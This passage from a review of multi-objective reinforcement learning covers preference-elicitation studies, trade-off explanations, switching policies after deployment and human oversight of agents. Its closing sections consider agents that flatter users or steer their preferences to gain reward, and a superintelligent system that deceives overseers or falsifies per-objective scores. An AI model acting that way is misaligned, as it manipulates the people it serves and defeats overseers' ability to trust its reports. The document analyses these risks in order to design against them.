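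Many experiments have this weakness because researchers tell participants what to prefer. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), for example, trained people to read reward functions and then had them judge mushrooms by those functions. This tests whether a method can recover a known preference, but not whether people know their own. Using participants' own preferences is difficult because, as *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) explains, nobody can determine a decision maker's "true" preference to check the answer against.

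Participants may also understand the task better than ordinary users would. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) gave online workers detailed instructions and a five-question screening quiz before asking about effort, expressiveness and trust. Such screening produces cleaner data, but a fitness app can't turn away users who misunderstand its limits. Neither of Zintgraf's tests followed up with participants, so the tests don't show whether they would have been happy with their choices a month later.

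### Explaining what a policy gives up

A user who sees only one policy may not realise that a better one exists. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested a remedy with a simulated delivery robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion on people in private areas. For each of these signals, their software looks for another Pareto-optimal route that does better on it, then shows the user what she would gain and lose by switching. For instance, a route might be five minutes shorter but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

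They recruited 106 people online and kept the data from the 99 who gave valid answers. Each participant received a set of preferences, stated as dollar costs, and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available. Half of the routes were optimal for those preferences, and half came from an agent with different preferences. Everyone saw the proposed route and its expected results, but only 50 participants also saw the alternatives.

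The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. The table shows the fitted model's probabilities for a typical participant and question.

| What participants saw | Robot shared their preferences | Robot had other preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed route only | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| Route and alternatives | 89% correct | 75% correct |

When people saw only the recommended plan, they did slightly worse than a coin toss at recognising a robot with the wrong preferences. They were also about as confident with such a robot as with one whose preferences matched theirs. This is strong evidence against showing a plan without alternatives, since users are unlikely to notice that the robot's preferences are wrong. But the participants knew their assigned preferences exactly and could use a calculator, so showing alternatives may help less when people's preferences are vague.

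One to three alternatives are manageable, but a full Pareto front can be far too large to read. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, propose grouping policies that have similar results and behave similarly. They represent each policy's behaviour by the five most important situations it encounters, where importance is the gap between the estimated returns of the best and worst actions:

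importance of state s = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A moment counts as important if braking or accelerating would make a large difference, which it wouldn't on an empty road. The software can then show a short video of these moments for a typical policy in each group.

They tried this on 12 policies for a simulated car on a motorway. Grouping the policies by results gave very different groups from grouping them by behaviour. Three fast policies had similar scores, but one kept a much larger distance from the car in front when overtaking, a difference that a table of scores would have hidden. For the fitness user, a summary of behaviour could reveal that Spoof consists of bus rides, which neither of its scores would show.

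Grouping policies can also hide important differences between them. Someone who sees only one policy from the fast group won't learn that the others overtake differently, so she should be able to view the rest of the group. Osika and colleagues had not yet tested whether their summaries help people decide, so they present user studies as the critical next step. *TREX* (2026) still finds that existing methods don't explain how particular patterns of behaviour contribute to each objective.

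*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from a related problem. In the study, 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They got 4.25 out of 6 right with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with an older one, in about the same time. The questions tested understanding of what the agents did, though, not the ability to choose between trade-offs.

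### Reviewing and switching after deployment

Preferences can change after the agent starts work. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point to how quickly public attitudes have shifted on climate change, animal rights and public health. An agent with a set of trained policies can switch between them at once, although training the set generally takes more computing.

Vamplew and colleagues build this into a cycle that they call review and adjust. The agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, and an overseer later reviews the results, either at regular intervals or after an incident. What happens next depends on what went wrong. Suppose the fitness user is unhappy after a month on Balance:

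- If her recovery was 5, as predicted, but she now wants more, she switches to Rest and nobody has to retrain anything.
- If her recovery was only 3, the agent's estimate was wrong and it needs more training.
- If her knee hurts, the designer has to add a signal and train new policies.

A low satisfaction rating alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. The separate scores make that possible, but somebody still has to look at them. Vamplew and colleagues allow the overseer to be a person, the agent itself or another AI system. An agent that reviews its own choices gives the user no independent check, so the person who bears the consequences, or somebody who answers to her, should make the final decision.

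Switching policies has drawbacks that a list of policies leaves out. Hayes and colleagues discuss governments that buy military equipment over many years. A new government may prefer a different plan, but changing plans can bring financial penalties, extra training and a period when the forces are unbalanced. A fitness user who goes from months of Rest straight to Push may injure herself, even though each plan's scores were accurate for someone already used to it. The list should therefore show the drawbacks of switching from the current policy to each alternative, and the agent may need a separate policy for the transition.

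Hayes and colleagues and Vamplew's group both argue for switching between policies, but neither group tested it on users. The video encoder that accepts a new bitrate target for each clip shows that a trained agent can follow changed instructions, but not whether people who change a trade-off get what they expected or notice in time that they should change it. A useful study would let people switch policies over several months, based on their own preferences, and compare what they expected from each switch with what they got.

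### Inconsistent answers

People contradict themselves, and a system that treats every answer as certain can rule out the policy they want. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that each comparison contains some random error. They keep contradictory answers in the data, and found that removing these answers made no significant difference. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, also keep a probability for each possible preference and update it after every answer. They tested their procedure numerically, not with people.

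The same tolerance can make a system slow to detect that someone has changed her mind. Suppose a fitness agent is estimating whether a user cares more about activity or recovery, and assumes that each of her answers is right 80 per cent of the time. It starts at even odds, and three answers in favour of activity raise the probability that she prefers activity to 98 per cent. If an injury then changes her priorities, she has to give three answers in favour of recovery just to return the estimate to even odds. A button that discards old answers would solve this at once, and she could still choose from the list directly.

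Some inconsistent answers reflect a change in circumstances rather than error. A user may want Push before a race and Rest afterwards, so the system should ask about her circumstances before it averages her answers.

### People who disagree

Asking better questions can't settle a conflict between people who want different things. Vamplew and colleagues note that even professional philosophers disagree about a wide range of ethical questions. A council choosing a dam policy can look at the trade-offs before it votes, but its members may still disagree about them.

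Some mathematical rules can shorten the list without choosing for the council. Hayes and colleagues describe Lorenz dominance, which compares policies by how well they treat the worst-off party and then by the running total as better-off parties are added. Suppose one dam policy gives farmers a utility of 9 and lakeside residents 2, while another gives them 5 and 6. Sorted from worst to best and then added up, the policies become

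(9, 2) → (2, 11)

(5, 6) → (5, 11)

The more equal policy does better on the first number and ties on the second, so it Lorenz-dominates the less equal policy, although neither Pareto-dominates the other. The council could drop the less equal policy and negotiate over the rest.

But the rule depends on comparing one group's utility with another's. If the farmers' scale doubles, the totals become (2, 20) and (6, 16), and neither policy dominates, so whoever sets the scales has already influenced the outcome. The rule also gives all parties equal claims, which people may dispute if one group faces a flood and the other a poor harvest.

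The two Amsterdam experts agreed when they ranked the traffic settings, but both worked for the city, so their agreement isn't evidence that cyclists and lorry drivers would have chosen the same setting. A procedure designed for one user can help each group work out what it wants, but it doesn't entitle any group to decide for the others.

### Decisions too fast for review

People can't approve each action of an agent that adjusts a tokamak's magnets 10,000 times a second. They can only choose its policy and limits beforehand and review the results later.

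Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent should recognise when it is too uncertain about which trade-off people would want, and ask them or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If nobody answers, the system can stop the line. But if the parrot flies straight into the machinery, there may be no time even for a safe shutdown, so the system has to act at once and report what it did. People can then decide whether they would have wanted something else.

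A later review can protect other parrots, but it can't help one that has already been harmed. For harms that people can't undo, the designer needs to set a limit or a safe default before the agent starts. In the cooled buildings, the ordinary controller provided that default. Asking for help also works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, so a system that confidently mistakes the parrot for packaging won't ask.

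### An agent that shapes the choice

Users can choose only from the options they are shown. If the list omits Balance, the fitness user has to choose between Push and Rest, and she may never suspect that there was a third plan. This can happen without bad intent, because training one agent for each set of weights would produce that list. The designer should therefore tell users how the software found the options and let them ask for others, such as a plan with at least 4 on both scores.

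The danger is greater when the agent can gain from influencing the user. An agent rewarded for satisfaction ratings gets more reward if it flatters the user, lowers her expectations or asks for a rating just after a good run. Letting the user choose from policies that are already trained avoids this incentive, as long as training never rewards a policy for being chosen. Asking the user questions during training can bring the incentive back. If the agent's future reward depends on its estimate of what she wants, it may gain by steering her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

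Designers can reduce this risk by having separate software select the questions and by keeping her answers out of the agent's reward while it interacts with her. They can also measure each policy's results independently and compare them with the predictions in the list. These measures don't stop an agent that talks to her every day from changing what she wants. The agents in the experiments by Zintgraf's and Sukkerd's groups had nothing to gain by manipulating participants, so the good results don't show how well people would resist an agent that had something to gain.

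Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might be motivated to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or might reason in ways that people can't follow. They argue that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying, and that separate objectives would make it more transparent than a single one. That advantage depends on who reports the scores, since an agent that could falsify a total score could also falsify the score for each objective.
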